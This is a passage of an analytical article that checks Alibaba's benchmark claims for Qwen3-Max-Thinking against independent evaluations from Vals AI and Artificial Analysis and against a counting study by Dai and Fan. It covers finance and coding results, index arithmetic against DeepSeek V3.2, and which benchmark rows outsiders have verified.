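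### Good at finance, worse at software

Vals AI published its findings on 4 February 2026. Qwen3-Max-Thinking came second on CorpFin, the firm's corporate finance test, behind Kimi K2.5. It also improved on the older Qwen3-Max by 10% on a test of financial research with tools. None of Alibaba's 19 benchmarks is about finance, so the January table doesn't show this strength.

Vals AI found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking did worse on two software benchmarks than the older Qwen3-Max, which doesn't reason at length before answering. The new model ranked 20th on SWE-bench Verified and 25th on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Vals AI attributed the drop to the new reasoning mode.

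The firm reported only a rank for SWE-bench Verified, which can't confirm or refute Alibaba's 75.3%. Many models had similar scores near the top of this benchmark, so 20th place could be a few points behind the leader or much further. A different harness could also lower the score by three or four points, as in Epoch AI's tests of two rivals, which would put Qwen3-Max-Thinking at 71% or 72% without any error by Alibaba. But that doesn't easily explain why the new model did worse than its predecessor if both ran under the same harness.

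A limit on output could explain this, because Vals AI allowed Qwen3-Max-Thinking a maximum of 32,000 tokens. If the limit covered both the reasoning and the answer, the model had to finish within 28% of its normal allowance, and an attempt that ran out would probably have failed. Vals AI's *Qwen 3 Max Preview* (2025) and *Qwen 3.5 Plus* list a limit about twice as high, 65,536 tokens, for two other Alibaba models. Qwen 3 Max Preview was an early release of the older Qwen3-Max, so the comparison may have favoured the predecessor.

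There are two reasons to doubt that the limit did much harm. It nearly equals Alibaba's separate allowance of 32,768 tokens for the answer, so it may not have restricted the reasoning at all. Under the same setting, the model also did about as well on two exams as Alibaba reported. One score in Vals AI's summary, 84.85% with a margin of 1.80 points, is exactly what 336 correct answers in two runs of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would give. Alibaba reported 87.4% on that exam. Another score, 84.98% with a margin of only 0.35 points, fits MMLU-Pro, which has thousands of questions. Alibaba reported 85.7% there.

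By the same calculation, the early Qwen3-Max scored 77.8% on GPQA and 83.5% on MMLU-Pro. Qwen3-Max-Thinking therefore scored about seven points higher on GPQA's science questions but only 1.4 points higher on the broader MMLU-Pro, which would be consistent with its extra training improving its reasoning more than its knowledge.

A third score in the summary, 20.23% with a margin of 4.28, fits 18 completed tasks out of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Alibaba's own February figure, 22.5%, corresponds to 20 tasks. Two organisations found nearly the same very low score, so an unsuitable harness at Alibaba is a less likely explanation, and the model seems to be poor at command-line work.

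Longer reasoning may not help much with such tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored no higher on SWE-bench Verified with extended thinking than without it. An agent learns what is wrong with a program mostly by running it and checking the result, and thinking longer before each step is a poor substitute for that.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking is also slow and can be expensive. Vals AI lists its latency as 6 minutes 11 seconds, compared with 54 seconds for the early Qwen3-Max. For the longest requests, it costs as much per token as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models. It is worse than its predecessor at caching. Caching stores text the model has already processed, so customers pay less when they send it again. Agents send much the same text at every step, so poor caching raises their cost considerably.

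### Why is DeepSeek V3.2 ahead on the index?

The index mostly measures different things from the January table in Alibaba Cloud's launch post, *Pushing Qwen3-Max-Thinking Beyond Its Limits*. They share five tests, at least in part, and in Alibaba's results Qwen3-Max-Thinking beats DeepSeek V3.2 on all five, by an average of 5.2 points. DeepSeek V3.2 has to make up that deficit on the index's other five tests, none of which is in the launch post.

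The rough estimate below shows where the two-point deficit on the index comes from. Each of the four categories counts for a quarter of the index, so their gaps must add up to −8 points. The estimate uses Alibaba's January gaps for the shared tests and Artificial Analysis's results for the others, assuming that tests count equally within a category.

| Category | Qwen3-Max-Thinking's gap to DeepSeek V3.2 on each test | Category gap |
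|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA −0.8, τ²-Bench +1.8 | +0.5 |
| Scientific reasoning | HLE +5.1, GPQA +5.0, CritPt about 0 | +3.4 |
| General | AA-Omniscience −11, AA-LCR +3.7, IFBench +10.2 | +1.0 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard and SciCode, unknown | −12.9 needed |

The −0.8 is the 16 Elo points divided by 20, as in the formula Artificial Analysis now uses. CritPt can't contribute much because even Claude Opus 4.5, which placed third on that test, solved only 4.6% of the problems.

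On these assumptions, Qwen3-Max-Thinking would have to trail DeepSeek V3.2 by about 13 points in coding, which is plausible given its Terminal-Bench 2.0 results. Part of the deficit could instead come from τ²-Bench's telecom cases, but Alibaba published only an average across three kinds of customer service, so the calculation can't show how much each test contributes.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking beats DeepSeek V3.2 on both of Alibaba's programming benchmarks, but these consist of contest problems and Python repairs, which would hardly reveal such a weakness. Terminal-Bench Hard includes jobs such as recovering a lost password, setting up a web server and modernising a program in COBOL, an old business programming language.

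The January table and version 4.0 of the index also weight subjects differently. Counting rows in the table gives the three mathematics benchmarks more weight than the two programming ones, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking beats DeepSeek V3.2 on all three mathematics benchmarks. The index has no mathematics contest. It also leaves out Arena-Hard v2, MultiChallenge and HLE with tools, where Qwen3-Max-Thinking has three of its four largest leads over DeepSeek V3.2.

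Different test settings explain much less. When Artificial Analysis tested both models under the same conditions, Qwen3-Max-Thinking still led DeepSeek V3.2 on HLE, by four points instead of five. The firm's methods don't seem biased against Alibaba, since it used an Alibaba model, Qwen3-235B, to simulate the customer in the phone cases and to grade the answers on AA-LCR.

DeepSeek V3.2's two-point lead on the index may also be partly luck. Terminal-Bench Hard has only 44 tasks, so a model that completes a quarter of them has a standard error of 6.5 points on the test, or about 0.8 on the whole index if the test makes up half of the coding category. The test therefore adds a standard error of about 1.2 index points to the gap between two such models. DeepSeek V3.2's lead is less than twice that, so the two models are best treated as roughly level on the index. Kimi K2.5's seven-point lead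 is too large to explain this way.

### A study of counting

At least one academic study has tested the model, though on a task very different from those in Alibaba's table. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested 205 models on counting identical items. A model sees one letter repeated, with commas in between, and has to state how many times it appears. The researchers add one letter at a time to find the length beyond which the model no longer usually gives the exact count.

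Qwen3-Max-Thinking counts reliably up to 55 items, close to the median of 50. The best model reaches 627. A single series of tests can be 20 to 30% off, so the difference between 55 and 50 is within that error.

The model's result is 55 with reasoning on or off. Across the 77 models that the researchers tested both ways, the median change was also zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan suggest that a written chain of thought helps when the model can write down an intermediate result and find its place again, which is hard when every item looks the same.

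Dai and Fan chose counting because long projects, like counting, may require keeping track of everything that has happened so far. Models that count further tend to manage longer tasks on a separate measure from the evaluation group METR, even after allowing for general ability. But Dai and Fan don't claim that counting is necessary or sufficient for long work. The study gives no reason to expect Qwen3-Max-Thinking to be unusually good at it, and doesn't test any of the 19 benchmark results.

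### Which rows have outsiders checked?

Outside testers have published scores that bear directly on four of the 19 rows, and a rank for a fifth.

| Outside evidence | Rows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A published score | IFBench | 71, against Alibaba's 70.9 |
| A published score | HLE | 26, against 30.2 |
| A score identified by its size and margin | GPQA | 84.8, against 87.4 |
| A score identified by its size and margin | MMLU-Pro | 85.0, against 85.7 |
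| A rank only | SWE-bench Verified | 20th at Vals AI |
| Included in the index, with no separate score in the January report | AA-LCR, τ²-Bench (phone cases) | – |
| No known outside test of this model | MMLU-Redux, C-Eval, LiveCodeBench v6, HMMT Feb 25, HMMT Nov 25, IMO-AnswerBench, HLE with tools, MultiChallenge, Arena-Hard v2, BFCL-V4, VitaBench, DeepPlanning | – |

The four independent scores are limited evidence, but none suggests that Alibaba misreported its results. One matches Alibaba's figure and two are within three points. The HLE score is lower than reported, but so is GPT-5.2's, by about the same amount.

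Twelve of the 19 benchmarks have no known outside test, including all four on which Qwen3-Max-Thinking comes first (C-Eval, HMMT Nov 25, HLE with tools and Arena-Hard v2). Alibaba's own staff carried out the reruns of HLE and DeepPlanning reported in research papers, so those don't count as outside tests.

Some of these checks would be cheap. HMMT Nov 25 has 30 problems, and at Alibaba's international price of $6 per million output tokens, one run would cost about $21 even if the model used its full token allowance on every problem. HLE with tools is harder to check because a tester would also need Alibaba's search software or a fair substitute.
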